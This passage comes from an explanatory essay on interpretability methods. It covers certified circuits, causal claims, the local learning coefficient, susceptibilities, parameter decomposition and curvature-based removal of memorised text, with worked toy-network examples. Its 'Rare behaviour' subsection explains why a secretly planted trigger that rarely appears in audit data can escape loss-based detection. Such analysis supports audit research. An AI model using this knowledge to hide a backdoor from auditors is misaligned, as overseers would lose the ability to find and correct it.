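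Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, address a different kind of instability, in which changing a few examples changes the circuit. They run a search many times, each time deleting most of the examples at random, and keep only the parts that the search nearly always includes. If each run deletes each example with a probability of 0.9, any four given examples are all deleted in 0.9⁴, or about 66 per cent, of runs. Changing those four examples could therefore affect only the other 34 per cent, so a part that the search included in more than 90 per cent of runs would still be in more than half. Because these frequencies are estimated from a limited number of runs, the guarantee holds with high confidence, not with certainty. Certified circuits were up to 80 per cent smaller than ordinary ones and up to 56 per cent more accurate, and they held up better on unfamiliar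 images.

The guarantee covers only changes to the examples. A search that always tests h1 before h2 would discard h1 on every subset of the data, so {h2} would be certified even though {h1} is just as good. MLP blocks that every task needs would presumably pass easily too. Certification is useful for ruling out circuits that depend on a few particular examples, but it doesn't show that a circuit is unique or specific to the task.

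### Saying which causal claim is at stake

Méloux and colleagues consider the view that an explanation only has to help us predict or control a network, in which case several different explanations may be acceptable. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, reply that success on the tested inputs doesn't guarantee success on others. They cite model edits that stop working when someone rephrases the prompt. If two explanations fit the tested cases equally well but differ on new ones, it matters which one is right.

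Joshi and colleagues propose that researchers state exactly what they claim. They use a hierarchy from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, which separates associations, the effects of interventions, and counterfactuals about a single case. For example, a probe may show that activations are associated with a model's refusals, and changing those activations may make refusals more frequent across a set of prompts. A further, counterfactual claim is that a certain change would have made the model refuse one particular prompt to which it gave a harmful answer. None of these establishes that the activations are the only mechanism of refusal.

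A pilot audit of 186 claims from 50 papers found that roughly half were worded in a way that could suggest more than the evidence supported. This figure depends on how the auditors interpreted common verbs. For example, they counted "encodes" as potentially a counterfactual claim, while many researchers use it to mean only that the information is present.

Joshi and colleagues also point out that patching can show that changing a part is sufficient to alter the output, but not that the part is necessary for the behaviour. They define necessity by a counterfactual: without the part, the output on this input would have been different. We can easily test this in a neural network by running the same input again with the part removed, but the result depends on what else is allowed to change. In the network with the backup unit, h1 supplies the whole output on every normal run, yet removing it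 changes nothing because k takes over. By that test h1 is unnecessary, but the test measures only what the network can do without h1. To measure what h1 normally contributes, we can hold k at its normal value of zero and then remove h1, which raises the loss to 1. Similarly, the 5 per cent drop that followed the removal of GPT-2's Name Movers measures how well the model copes without them, and is weak evidence of how much of the answer they normally supply.

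## Evidence from the loss landscape: which weight changes are costly

Ablation and patching change a network's activations. We can also change its weights and see how much the loss rises, which is a more direct way to look for commitments. The loss landscape is the loss as a function of all the weights. Each setting of the weights is a point, its loss is the height at that point, and training ends near the bottom of a valley. Can we infer what the network has learned from the shape of that valley?

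Usually one straight line fits scattered data best, and any change to its slope or height makes the fit worse. A neural network often has many equally good weight settings, as the toy network does, so the bottom of the valley can be a line, a surface, or several of these crossing. Sumio Watanabe's singular learning theory covers such models, which are called singular.

### An exponent that counts constraints

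In the toy network, the loss is (w1 + w2 − 1)² + w3², and training ended at (0.5, 0.5, 0). The curvature in a direction is the second derivative of the loss along it. The curvature is 4 when w1 and w2 increase equally, 2 when only w3 changes, and 0 when w1 increases and w2 decreases by the same amount. The loss therefore constrains the first two directions but not the third.

Now take all the settings near the trained weights whose loss is below a small number ε. Across the two constrained directions they fill an ellipse with half-widths √(ε/2) and √ε, whose area is proportional to ε. Along the free direction they run to the edge of whatever neighbourhood we chose. The volume of low-loss settings therefore shrinks in proportion to ε, whereas with three constrained directions it would shrink in proportion to ε^(3/2). Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, define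 the local learning coefficient (LLC), written λ, as this exponent:

V(ε) ∝ ε^λ.

The toy network has λ = 1, less than the 3/2 we would get by counting each of its three weights as one half. If b always equalled a, the loss would constrain only the sum of the weights, and λ would be 1/2. We can also read λ as the number of extra bits needed to specify the low-loss region when we halve an already small ε. In the toy network, halving ε halves the region's volume, so specifying the region takes one more bit.

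Counting curved directions doesn't always give the right exponent. If the loss rises only as w⁴ along a direction, the curvature at the bottom is zero, but the low-loss range still shrinks as ε^(1/4), so the direction contributes 1/4. Similarly, if a product of two weights, u·v, replaces w3 in the toy network, its part of the loss is u²v². This has no curvature at u = v = 0, but raising both weights together increases the loss. The exponent for this part is 1/2, and the volume also has a logarithmic factor. Watanabe showed that the volume follows a law of this form for singular models in general, and that λ is always a rational number.

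### Accuracy against volume

The exponent matters for learning because Bayesian inference spreads its belief over all settings of the weights, so a region gains from being large as well as from fitting the data. After n examples, settings whose loss exceeds the minimum by much more than 1/n have lost most of their share. The remaining volume is proportional to (1/n)^λ, and its negative logarithm is λ·log n plus a constant. Adding the misfit at the bottom of the valley gives the free energy,

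F ≈ n·L + λ·log n,

where L is the loss at the bottom. Inference favours the region with the lowest F.

Suppose one solution has a loss of 0.10 and λ = 1, and another has a loss of 0.09 and λ = 10. The second has an advantage of 0.01·n from its lower loss and a penalty of 9·log n from its greater complexity. These are equal at about 8,100 examples, so inference favours the simpler solution below that number and the more accurate one above it. This suggests that learning could proceed in stages, but the formula describes Bayesian inference with a growing dataset and applies to gradient descent only by analogy.

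### Estimating the LLC

Nobody can measure the volume directly in a space with millions of dimensions. Lau and colleagues instead draw settings w near the trained weights w*, with probability proportional to

exp(−nβ·L(w) − (γ/2)·‖w − w*‖²),

and estimate the LLC as

λ̂ = nβ·(average loss of the draws − L(w*)).

β sets how strongly the draws are weighted toward low loss, and γ sets how strongly they are held near w*. The draws come from stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), which takes ordinary training steps on small batches of data, adds random noise to each step, and pulls the weights back toward w*. When there are more free directions, the noise can move the weights more easily without raising the loss, so the estimate is lower.

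For the toy network we can work out the answer exactly. With R = nβ/γ, a direction with curvature c contributes

½ · cR/(1 + cR).

The contributions of the three directions add up to 0.996 at R = 100, close to the true value of 1, but to only 0.73 at R = 1, because the tether then has much of the effect that the loss should have.

Lau and colleagues checked their estimator on deep linear networks with up to 100 million parameters. Mathematicians have derived the learning coefficients of these networks, which can compute only linear functions, and the estimates matched well. No one has derived the coefficient for ResNet18, an image classifier, so its estimates are useful only for comparison. Higher learning rates, smaller batches and more momentum (a training setting that carries part of each step over to the next) all lowered its LLC and raised its accuracy on test images, even where the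 training loss had reached zero.

### Stages of training

Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, used the LLC to look for stages in the training of a two-layer language model with 3 million parameters. They estimated the LLC at many points during training and drew a boundary wherever its curve briefly levelled off, which gave five stages. In the first, up to step 900, the model learned which token tends to follow which. By step 6,500 it had learned common sequences of three or four tokens. Over the next two stages it formed an induction circuit. One set of heads in this circuit attends to the previous token, and another uses their output to find an earlier occurrence of the current token and predict whatever followed it. Hoogland and colleagues found no significant change in the fifth stage.

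Researchers already knew about the induction circuit, so here the LLC detected known structure and showed when it developed. The result was less expected for a second model, with about 50,000 parameters, which received pairs of numbers generated by a hidden linear rule and had to predict the next output. Its LLC fell markedly between steps 40,000 and 320,000. Over the same period, its predictions kept improving on typical inputs but got worse on unusually large ones, and many weights in its final normalisation layer dropped to zero.

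The LLC revealed a change that would have been easy to miss from the loss alone, because the loss was improving. But Hoogland and colleagues needed other measurements to identify the change, and they only conjecture that the collapsing weights explain part of the fall in the LLC. They also expect only "macroscopic" changes to produce visible plateaus. Similar stages appeared when they repeated the training from different random starting points.

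### From whole networks to components

A refined LLC lets only one component's weights vary, or measures the loss on a chosen kind of data. In the toy network, each weight taken alone has a refined LLC of 1/2, because moving it while the others stay fixed raises the loss. The three add up to 3/2, but the whole network has an LLC of 1, because w1 and w2 can compensate for each other only when both are free to move. As with ablation, we can't add up results for single parts when some parts are redundant.

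An earlier study used refined LLCs to separate the roles of attention heads in the same 3-million-parameter language model. Some were induction heads, a type already known. The study called six other heads in the second layer "multigram heads". This name was based partly on ablating the heads, which mainly hurt the prediction of common token sequences, including sequences with gaps.

Baker, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Structural Inference*, extended this approach by asking how a component responds when the mixture of data shifts slightly. They call the response a susceptibility and estimate it from draws near the trained weights:

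χ = −Cov(φ, ΔL).

For each draw, φ is the rise in loss caused by changing the component's weights, and ΔL is the draw's loss on the new data minus its loss on the original data. Cov is their covariance across draws.

Suppose we mix in data in which b is always absent (zero). If we vary w3 alone, φ is w3² and ΔL is −w3², so the covariance is negative and χ is positive, which means the constraint on w3 loosens as b becomes rarer. If we vary w1 or w2 alone, the loss is the same on both kinds of data, so χ is zero. The susceptibility therefore links w3 to b, and in this small case it detects that the network has learned to ignore b.

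Baker and colleagues measured how each of the language model's sixteen heads responded to individual tokens in context, then looked for groups of heads whose responses varied together. The largest pattern was nearly uniform across heads and reflected where words begin and end. It accounted for 95 per cent of the variance in the first layer and 99 per cent in the second. The next pattern accounted for only 1.8 and 0.4 per cent, but it separated the five heads of the known induction circuit from all the others, and did so in four independently trained models. A third pattern partly matched heads that ablations had linked to closing brackets.

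The method recovered known structure without using activations or a prior list of circuits. The new claim, that heads outside the induction circuit suppress its predictions, is harder to evaluate because a preliminary comparison found no simple relation between susceptibilities and the usual measure of suppression, which is a neuron's direct effect on the output scores.

### Clusters of responses

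In *Towards Spectroscopy*, Gordon, Baker and colleagues (2026) applied the method to Pythia-14M, an open language model with 14 million parameters. They computed every attention head's response to each of 780,000 tokens in context and linked tokens that produced similar responses. They then searched the resulting graph for groups of tokens with many links among themselves and few to other tokens.

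The search found 510 clusters. Some clusters distinguish different uses of the same symbol, such as an asterisk that multiplies two numbers and one that marks italics. Others group different tokens that have the same role, such as "will", "must", "should" and "would" after a subject. A language model wrote the cluster labels and the researchers reviewed them. In most of a random sample of 30 clusters, a single theme described more than 90 per cent of the tokens.

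Gordon and colleagues compared the clusters with sparse autoencoder latents from the larger Pythia-70M. They counted a match when a latent was unusually active on a cluster's tokens and mostly quiet on those of other clusters, and found one for 259 clusters, or 50.8 per cent. Feature extraction did not necessarily miss the rest, because the two models differ and each token belongs to only one cluster, whereas several latents can be active on it at once. They present the comparison as evidence that the two methods find similar structure. For example, both find a chain of patterns for the successive parts of an HTML tag.

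Clusters might reveal more about patterns in the text than about the model, as happened when SAEs scored well on untrained networks. But the theory behind susceptibilities predicts that a model responds weakly to a pattern until it has learned it, and Gordon and colleagues cite work on a 3-million-parameter model in which these responses began small and grew during training. Tokens that formed clusters in Pythia-14M also stayed closer together than random groups in models with up to 1.4 billion parameters, although direct searches of those larger models found only 241 to 358 clusters. The number of clusters is not a count of what a model has learned, because the extra parameters may make sampling harder, or responses to many more patterns may blur the boundaries between clusters.

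### A comparison with a known circuit

Researchers have applied the LLC and related measures to language models with several billion parameters, but at that scale they have usually lacked an independent account of what the components do. Ji, Wang and Sun (2026), in *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, first used interventions to find a circuit in Pythia-1B that predicts closing brackets. The circuit consists of 26 of the model's 144 attention heads and MLP blocks. Removing the part of the activations that tracks open brackets cut accuracy on closing brackets from 61.4 to 14.8 per cent, while removing random parts of the same size left it near 60.

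They then measured how tightly the loss constrains each component's weights, using the change in the model's predictions as the loss. At the end of training, the LLC estimates ranked the components much as ablation did, with a rank correlation of 0.64. On natural text containing brackets, where they had not identified the circuit, the correlation fell to 0.16.

Ji and colleagues also followed each component's total curvature and the effect of ablating it through 154 saved checkpoints. Changes in the two had a median correlation of 0.51 after they controlled for overall progress in training. However, pairing each component's curvature with the typical ablation effect across the whole model gave almost the same correlation, 0.50. Most of the agreement therefore came from a trend that the components shared, which would not help locate the circuit.

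One component-specific geometric measure is the curvature of the loss as a component's output is scaled slightly up or down. Changes in this curvature had a correlation of 0.97 with changes in ablation effects. Such scaling is close to a very small ablation, so the agreement is less surprising than it may seem. An estimate that counts constrained directions correlated fairly well with ablation effects outside the circuit (0.47) but hardly at all inside it (0.09). According to Ji and colleagues, the loss constrains the same directions more strongly as a circuit component becomes more important, so the count doesn't change.

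Redundancy caused difficulty, as expected, because ablating the eight first-layer heads together does much more damage than the sum of their separate effects. The sum of their separate curvatures tracked the sum of their separate ablation effects (0.71), but not the effect of removing all eight (0.03). The curvature measurements therefore recovered part of a circuit that interventions had already established, but examining one component at a time would have missed the heads' joint effect with either method.

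### What the geometry leaves out

The argument for studying geometry is that different internal structures produce differently shaped valleys. Murfet and Troiani make this precise for their noisy Turing machines. For each entry i in a machine's code, they define g_i(x) as the number of ways misreading that entry changes the output on an input x. The curvature that links entries i and j is then proportional to the average of g_i(x)·g_j(x) over the inputs. This average is large when the two entries affect the same inputs and zero when they affect separate ones.

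The toy network has a similar formula, in which the activations replace the counts. Half the curvature linking two weights is the average of h_i·h_j, which is 1 for the two copies of a and 0 for a copy of a and b. But this average doesn't depend on the target. If we train the network to output b, the loss becomes

(w1 + w2)² + (w3 − 1)².

The curvatures are still 4, 2 and 0, and λ is still 1. A network that outputs a and ignores b has the same complete curvature matrix as one that outputs b and ignores a. The matrix shows which combinations of weights are constrained, but we need the weights themselves to find out what those combinations are constrained to do.

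The result is this extreme only because the output is a weighted sum of fixed activations. In deeper networks, where weights multiply one another, the shape of the valley does depend on the solution. For example, if the output is u·v·a and the target is a, the loss has curvatures of 4 and 0 at u = v = 1. If the target is always zero, the curvature at u = v = 0 is zero in every direction. But many solutions could share the same λ, so we can't tell from λ alone which one training found.

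All of these studies therefore needed something else to produce a readable explanation. Hoogland and colleagues used tests designed for each model, Baker and colleagues compared heads with roles established by ablation, and Gordon and colleagues read the tokens in each cluster. These methods are legitimate, but they have familiar problems. For example, a short label may not cover everything in a cluster.

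### Sampling, settings and the singular limit

The estimates also depend on how well the sampler works. *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (2025) objects that SGLD needs many passes through the data to converge, and proposes a different estimate of local volume that needs only a few samples. Baker and colleagues call sampling quality their method's main limitation and say that the effect of the sampling settings is still poorly understood.

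Ji and colleagues found that standard sampler settings moved each weight in Pythia-1B by several times its typical size, far enough to change the model's predictions. With a tether strong enough to prevent this, the estimates reflected only the tether. They therefore limited their measurements to a region where the predictions stayed nearly the same. There, the estimate depended almost entirely on curvature, with other effects contributing about 0.03 per cent at one representative setting. Hoogland and colleagues had reported that summary statistics of curvature did not show the stage boundaries that appeared in the LLC of their regression model. Both results could be right, because a simple summary such as total curvature loses information that a count of constrained directions keeps, and because other properties of the landscape also affect a sampler that moves further.

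The limit that defines the LLC has a deeper problem. If the toy network's loss also includes one millionth of (w1 − w2)², the direction that was exactly free now has a curvature of 0.000004. The table shows the estimates with and without this term.

| R = nβ/γ | Exactly free direction | Almost free direction |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| 100 | 0.996 | 0.996 |
| 1,000,000 | 1.00 | 1.40 |
| 1,000,000,000 | 1.00 | 1.50 |

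With the extra term, the true LLC is 3/2, because no direction is exactly free. The estimate at R = 100 is far from this value, but it is more useful for most purposes because it describes the network as having two strong constraints and one negligible one.

Dmitry Vaintrob makes a related objection in the online essay *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning*. He accepts that the theory is correct for a fixed network as the number of examples grows without bound. But a network with very many parameters may need an unrealistic amount of data before the formula becomes accurate. In the worst case, this amount is exponential in the number of parameters. The theory's guarantees also require exact degeneracy, which a small approximation error can destroy.

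One of his examples is the factorisation of a weight matrix into two smaller ones. The theory gives a clear answer if some of the matrix's singular values, which measure how strongly it acts in different directions, are exactly zero and the rest are well above zero. In real networks most of them decline gradually, so there is no gap between those that count as zero and those that don't. His other example is a network that learns modular addition, which wraps around like the hours on a clock. A different theory successfully predicts this network's free energy by treating each neuron's weights as random draws from a fixed distribution. The leading term is an integral over that distribution and need not be a rational number, whereas the LLC must be.

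Ji and colleagues' measurements support part of this objection. The curvatures in Pythia-1B also have no gap, so the number of constrained directions keeps growing as R increases, roughly as R^0.6 between R = 10,000 and R = 1,000,000. It would be wrong to report any of these numbers as the component's LLC without stating the setting.

Vaintrob praises the experimental work on susceptibilities and argues that free energy and similar quantities from statistical physics are meaningful whether or not a singularity explains them. That seems right for our purposes too, because an increase in loss measured at a stated scale is evidence of a commitment at that scale, even if the limiting theory doesn't apply.

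### Rare behaviour

Average loss is a poor guide to rare behaviour. Suppose a trigger appears once in 100,000 tokens, and removing the network's learned response to it would raise the loss by 10 nats each time. A nat is a unit of surprisal based on natural logarithms, so a rise of 10 nats means the network gives the right token about 22,000 times less probability. The average loss would still rise by only 0.0001 nats, which is one part in 20,000 for a model with a loss of 2 nats.

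The sampler would have trouble detecting such a small constraint. Suppose b is zero in the toy network except on one input in 100,000. The loss is then

(w1 + w2 − 1)² + w3²/100,000.

At R = 100 the estimated LLC is 0.50, the same as if changing w3 had no effect on the loss. The true LLC is still 1, because in the limit even a tiny increase in loss counts in full. We would have to raise R into the millions to bring the estimate most of the way to 1. Measuring changes in the predictions, as Ji and colleagues do, has the same problem if we average those changes over ordinary inputs.

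One reply is to change the data mixture. If half of the inputs contain b, the last term of the loss becomes w3²/2 and the estimate at R = 100 rises to 0.99. Refined LLCs and susceptibilities allow this kind of comparison, and a researcher who suspects a particular trigger can add text that contains it.

An auditor looking for a secretly planted trigger can't build the right data mixture without guessing the trigger, or at least the kind of text in which it occurs. If the trigger never appears in the sample, changing weights that affect only the response to it won't raise the measured loss, however much damage that response could do. Baker and colleagues chose their alternative data from recognised sources, such as computer code and legal text. Gordon and colleagues examined single tokens, which avoids averaging over all the text, but a trigger that appears once in 100,000 tokens would occur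 only about eight times in their sample of 780,000, and the smallest cluster among their illustrated examples contains 60 tokens.

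## Evidence from taking the weights apart: decomposition and perturbation

Researchers must decide what counts as a component before they can measure how tightly the loss constrains it. They have mostly used attention heads and MLP blocks, which are units of a network's design and may not be the units of what it learned. Parameter decomposition is a method for finding better units in the weights. It involves writing the weights as a sum of parts and searching for a split in which the network needs only a few parts to process each input.

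### Parts that add up to the network

Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, give the example of a network that has stored the fact that the sky is blue, perhaps across several layers. They contend that this fact is stored in a single direction in the space of all the weights. Changing the weights along that direction changes the output on inputs that require the fact, while removing the direction should make no difference on other inputs.

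Attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD) trains a set of parts, each with as many parameters as the network, to meet three requirements. First, the parts must sum to the original weights, so APD penalises the squared difference. Second, few parts should be needed on any one input. APD uses gradients to estimate each part's effect on the output, adds up only the k parts with the largest effects, and trains this reduced network to match the original's output. Third, each part should be simple, occupying few layers and acting along few directions in each. Without this last requirement, APD could return the whole network as one part.

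Braun and colleagues tested APD on three small networks whose solutions they knew. One represented more features than it had dimensions, and APD found one part for each feature. Another spread its computations over several layers, and APD found parts that also spanned layers. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) gives three reasons why APD was hard to apply to larger networks. Every part needs as much memory as the whole network, the results depend heavily on k, which nobody knows in advance for a real model, and gradients often give a poor estimate of what removing a part would do.

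### Training by random removal

Stochastic parameter decomposition (SPD) splits each weight matrix into parts of the form u·vᵀ. Each part measures the activations along one direction, v, and produces output along another, u. Small additional networks predict how important each part is on each input, as a number g between 0 and 1. During training, SPD multiplies each part by a random number between g and 1, so a part with g = 1 is unchanged, while a part with g = 0 can be scaled down by any amount or removed. The loss penalises differences between the sum of the parts and the original weights, changes in the output caused by the random multipliers, and large values of g. This last penalty pushes g down until the random scaling begins to damage the output.

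Suppose we treat the toy network's weights, (0.5, 0.5, 0), as one part. With multiplier m the output is m·a, and the squared error is (1 − m)². Its average over all multipliers between g and 1 is

(1 − g)²/3.

If the penalty on importance is 0.1·g, the total is smallest at g = 0.85, where it is 0.09. Suppose we split the weights into (0.5, 0, 0) and (0, 0.5, 0). Every input contains a, and removing either part halves the output, so both are needed every time. The smallest possible total rises to 0.17, so training favors the single part. Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey argue more generally that if training split one needed part in two, both halves would still be needed and the penalty would go up.

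This describes the network better than a list of its units does, because it treats the two copies of a as one mechanism. But it also includes the arbitrary way the weight is split between those copies, so the equivalent network (0.9, 0.1, 0) would yield a different part. It also fails to show that ignoring b is part of what the network has learned. The procedure multiplies weights by numbers between 0 and 1, which leaves w3 at zero, so it never tests what would happen if b began to affect the output.

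### Why every combination has to work

An SAE can lower its sparsity penalty on the toy network by using latents for combinations of a and b. A similar split of the weights fails, even with a preference for few parts, because the multipliers may leave unimportant parts in place. Suppose we use two identical parts, both (0.5, 0.5, 0), and mark one as important only when b = 1 and the other only when b = −1. A third part, (−0.5, −0.5, 0), is never important and makes the parts sum to the network's weights. If we keep only the important part on each input, the network outputs a every time. But when b = 1, also keeping the second copy and dropping the third part gives an output of 2a and a loss of 1.

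Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, use this argument to rule out a giant lookup table with one part per training example. Their method, adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD), is the main successor to SPD. Random multipliers seldom produce the most damaging combination, so VPD also trains an adversary to search for it. When they made eight times as many parts available, the number in use stayed at 6,500 to 7,000, whereas the number of transcoder latents in use grew roughly in line with dictionary size.

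The method still favors some decompositions over others. Suppose the toy network's target is a + b and its weights are (0.5, 0.5, 1). If a and b are both always present, a single part that covers everything incurs half the penalty of separate parts for a and b, so the method merges them.

If each input contains either a or b but never both, SPD's penalty is the same for merged and separate parts, because one part is important for each input in both cases. Bushnaq and colleagues saw signs of this problem in parts that seemed to do two unrelated jobs. They added a penalty proportional to N·log₂(1 + N), where N is the number of inputs on which a part is important. This penalty grows slightly faster than N. For 1,000 inputs divided equally between a and b, the merged part scores 9,967 and the separate parts score 8,969 together, so separate parts now have the lower penalty. They say they are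 not confident that this penalty is the best choice. Testing every combination prevents the SAE's error in the toy network, but the parts found still depend on what occurs together in the data and on the form of the penalty.

### A language model in 10,000 parts

*Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025), which came between SPD and VPD, extended SPD from toy networks to small transformers. It also describes a related method, local loss landscape decomposition, which looks for directions in weight space that reconstruct the gradients on individual examples rather than reconstructing the weights themselves.

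Bushnaq and colleagues tested VPD on a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters, apparently the largest that researchers have decomposed as a whole. However, they left out the tables that convert tokens to activations and back, so they decomposed only about 28 million of the parameters. The decomposition used about 10,000 parts, of which an average of 205 were important at each position in the text.

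| What runs | Loss | Training needed to reach this loss |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All the parts | 2.72 | 82% |
| Unimportant parts shrunk at random | 2.84 | 27% |
| Important parts only | 2.94 | 12% |

The last column gives the share of its training that the original model had completed when it reached the same loss. Keeping only the important parts raises the loss to a level the original model had passed much earlier in training.

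The adversary does more damage. After 20 search steps, it can change the model's predictions by a KL divergence of 0.83, where 0 means no change. After 320 steps the divergence reaches 40, so some combinations of supposedly unimportant parts do matter. Bushnaq and colleagues argue that we shouldn't expect complete robustness, because unused parts all have tiny accidental effects that normally cancel, and an adversary can keep the ones that push in the same direction and remove the rest. That seems reasonable, but they have no firm answer to how much robustness is enough, so for now whether a part counts as unimportant depends on how hard someone has searched for a way to make it matter.

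An example from Bushnaq and colleagues shows why the adversary is still useful. Given an opening angle bracket, the letter u, a comma and the letter v, the model assigns a probability of 0.547 to a closing angle bracket. They searched for parts that could make this prediction with everything else removed, and found 14. When they also required the prediction to hold up against the adversary, they found 158 parts, and the set of 14 failed that test completely.

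They then removed the parts of the larger set that write the second attention layer's output. With everything outside the set switched off, which is the usual test of a circuit's faithfulness, the probability of the bracket stayed near 1, which would wrongly suggest that these parts do nothing. With the adversary, it fell to 0.021, close to the 0.015 that resulted from removing the same parts from the full model at the position of the v.

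Some evidence also suggests that VPD's parts belong to the model and don't just imitate it. Bushnaq and colleagues compared them with transcoders that were also trained to preserve the model's final output. Replacing all four MLP blocks with transcoders raised the loss by as little as 0.18 when each transcoder received the original model's activations, as in training, but by about 3 when each received the slightly wrong activations produced by the transcoders before it. The transcoders had learned to work with the original activations. VPD's parts raised the loss by 0.32 to 0.42 in both cases, which is much more consistent, though worse than the best transcoders given the original activations.

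The parts cross the boundaries between attention heads. In this model, a pair of parts that are important at more than 96 per cent of positions directs attention to recent tokens in several heads. By contrast, researchers often describe attention to the previous token as the work of a single head.

### Uniqueness, labels and expense

Two runs of VPD with different random seeds don't find the same parts, as they should if the parts were the network's real units. Bushnaq and colleagues matched each part to its nearest counterpart in another run and scored their similarity on a scale where 1 means the same direction. The average was 0.28 for whole parts and about 0.5 for their reading or writing directions alone. Untrained parts score 0.01 and 0.13, so the agreement is far better than chance, but ordinary transcoders reach between 0.61 and 0.81. They suggest that a network may have a whole space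 of equally good decompositions. In that case, a particular part is no more intrinsic to the network than a particular SAE latent is, even if the network depends on the computation that the part helps to describe.

The parts also come without names, so Bushnaq and colleagues gave a language model up to 30 passages in which a part was important, along with statistics on the tokens involved, and asked for an eight-word label. Some parts respond mainly to the start of a text, but the labels didn't reflect this. In a test where a language model had to spot the one passage that didn't belong with the others, VPD's parts did about as well as transcoder latents, but only after the researchers ignored importances below 0.1. The problems with labelling latents from their strongest examples apply here too.

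A part has a writing direction that researchers can edit. Bushnaq and colleagues chose a part that was active on the first character of emoticons and changed what it wrote, which made the model complete them as surprised faces. Conventional fine-tuning on 947 examples had the same effect with fewer side effects, and Bushnaq and colleagues acknowledge that they picked a task that suited their method.

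The amount of compute required may be the most serious obstacle. Judging from its published dimensions, the network that predicts the importances has about 540 million parameters, eight times as many as the model it helps to explain. Vigouroux and Sharkey, in *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks*, use less compute by decomposing only what a model uses on chosen inputs and leaving everything else in one large part. They extracted a submodel from a four-layer transformer that handles only CSS, the language that sets the appearance of web pages. However, the researcher has to know which inputs to choose, which is a common difficulty in looking for hidden behaviour.

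In *Weights Read and Write Features*, Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026) decompose weights from much larger models, up to the 8-billion-parameter Qwen-3-8B, but only one matrix per model. They tie each part to a feature in the activations, so the part is active only when that feature is present. They train the parts to reproduce the matrix's output rather than the model's final output. On a matrix from Gemma-2-2B, a judge picked out the odd passage 62 per cent of the time using their parts and 20 per cent using VPD's, no better than guessing.

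To get there, Cao and colleagues dropped VPD's loss terms for the weights and for ablation, having found that they had mixed or negative effects. But those terms distinguish components that are parts of the network from components that only reproduce its output. In the toy network, for example, the two copies of (0.5, 0.5, 0) that alternate according to b would reproduce the output perfectly. Cao and colleagues also show that a transcoder is a special case of their method. At 8 billion parameters, then, parameter decomposition has become easier to read partly by becoming more like feature extraction.

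### Removing the flattest directions

Curvature offers a simpler way to divide the weights, with no search for parts. *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature* (2025) ranks directions in a model's weight matrices by how sharply the loss curves along them and removes those at the flat end. It estimates the curvature with a standard approximation called K-FAC. Each direction pairs a pattern in a layer's input with a pattern in its output, and K-FAC takes the curvature to be proportional to

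λ·μ,

where λ is the average squared strength of the input pattern and μ is the average squared slope of the loss with respect to the output pattern. A direction is therefore flat if its input pattern is rare or weak, or if the loss hardly depends on what it writes. In the toy network, which has only one output, the three values of λ are 2, 1 and 0, exactly half the true curvatures.

To see what this has to do with memorisation, suppose the toy network has to output a + b, but b is zero except on one input in 100. The trained weights are (0.5, 0.5, 1), and the loss is

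(w1 + w2 − 1)² + (w3 − 1)²/100.

The curvature along w3 is 0.02, compared with 4 for raising w1 and w2 together. Removing the flat directions changes the weights to (0.5, 0.5, 0). This raises the average loss by only 0.01, but the output is now off by 1 on every input that contains b. A memorised passage should behave like b. The weights that store it may matter a lot for that passage, but few other passages depend on them, so they look flat on average, while the weights behind a skill that many passages require look steep.

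Removing the flat directions from language models sharply reduces their recitation of memorised text. It also harms arithmetic and the recall of facts, while logical reasoning largely survives. In one of the paper's samples, the original model continued website boilerplate with "item has been saved to read later from any device", while the edited model wrote "item is currently saved to" and then diverged. Given a long list of numbers, the edited model reproduced the first few, then wrote 019, 029 and 039 in place of 018, 028 and 038. With a rival method for removing memorised text, the model still reproduced the list but repeated the word "measure" in place of the boilerplate. An edit based on singular values, which take no account of the loss, kept more of the original wording. These few samples can't show how often any of this happens, but they illustrate how forgetting a text differs from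 losing the ability to write one.

The damage to arithmetic suggests that models do sums with weights they use for little else. They may still be using a general procedure for addition rather than memorised answers, since such a procedure would also look flat if most text contained no sums. Arithmetic may also be more fragile because one wrong digit makes an answer wrong, while a badly chosen word doesn't always ruin an argument. Flatness depends on the data, and on a dataset of only sums the same directions could be among the steepest.

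### One image, two networks

*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (2025) compares how two networks respond to changes in their weights. Both draw the same picture of a skull by taking the position of each point and returning its shade. One network came from Picbreeder, a website where people bred pictures over many generations by choosing the variants they liked. The other was trained with gradient descent to reproduce the picture. Changing weights in the bred network alters the skull's shape but tends to keep it symmetric, while similar changes in the trained network break the symmetry.

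The paper calls the trained network's representation fractured and entangled. It is fractured because the network splits what could be a single piece of information into separate pieces, and entangled because those pieces interfere with behaviour that should be independent of them. *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (2025) makes the general point in causal terms, arguing that two representations can match in everything we observe and still differ when we intervene.

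We can reproduce the contrast with a picture one line high, whose brightness at position x is |x|. One network computes |x| and multiplies it by a weight w = 1. Another has a unit for the right half, max(x, 0), and one for the left half, max(−x, 0), with weights u = v = 1. The pictures are identical. Changing w makes the first picture brighter or darker but can't make it lopsided, whereas changing u alone ruins the symmetry of the second. If both halves count equally, the second network's loss is proportional to

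(u − 1)² + (v − 1)².

In the second network, raising both weights by 0.2 keeps the picture symmetric and raising one while lowering the other does not, but both changes increase the loss by exactly the same amount. This network has therefore not learned symmetry itself, although its output is perfectly symmetric. It has learned the correct brightness for each side separately, and the two values happen to match. VPD's penalties would also distinguish the two networks, since they favour a single part for the first, needed everywhere, and two parts for the second, each needed on only one side.

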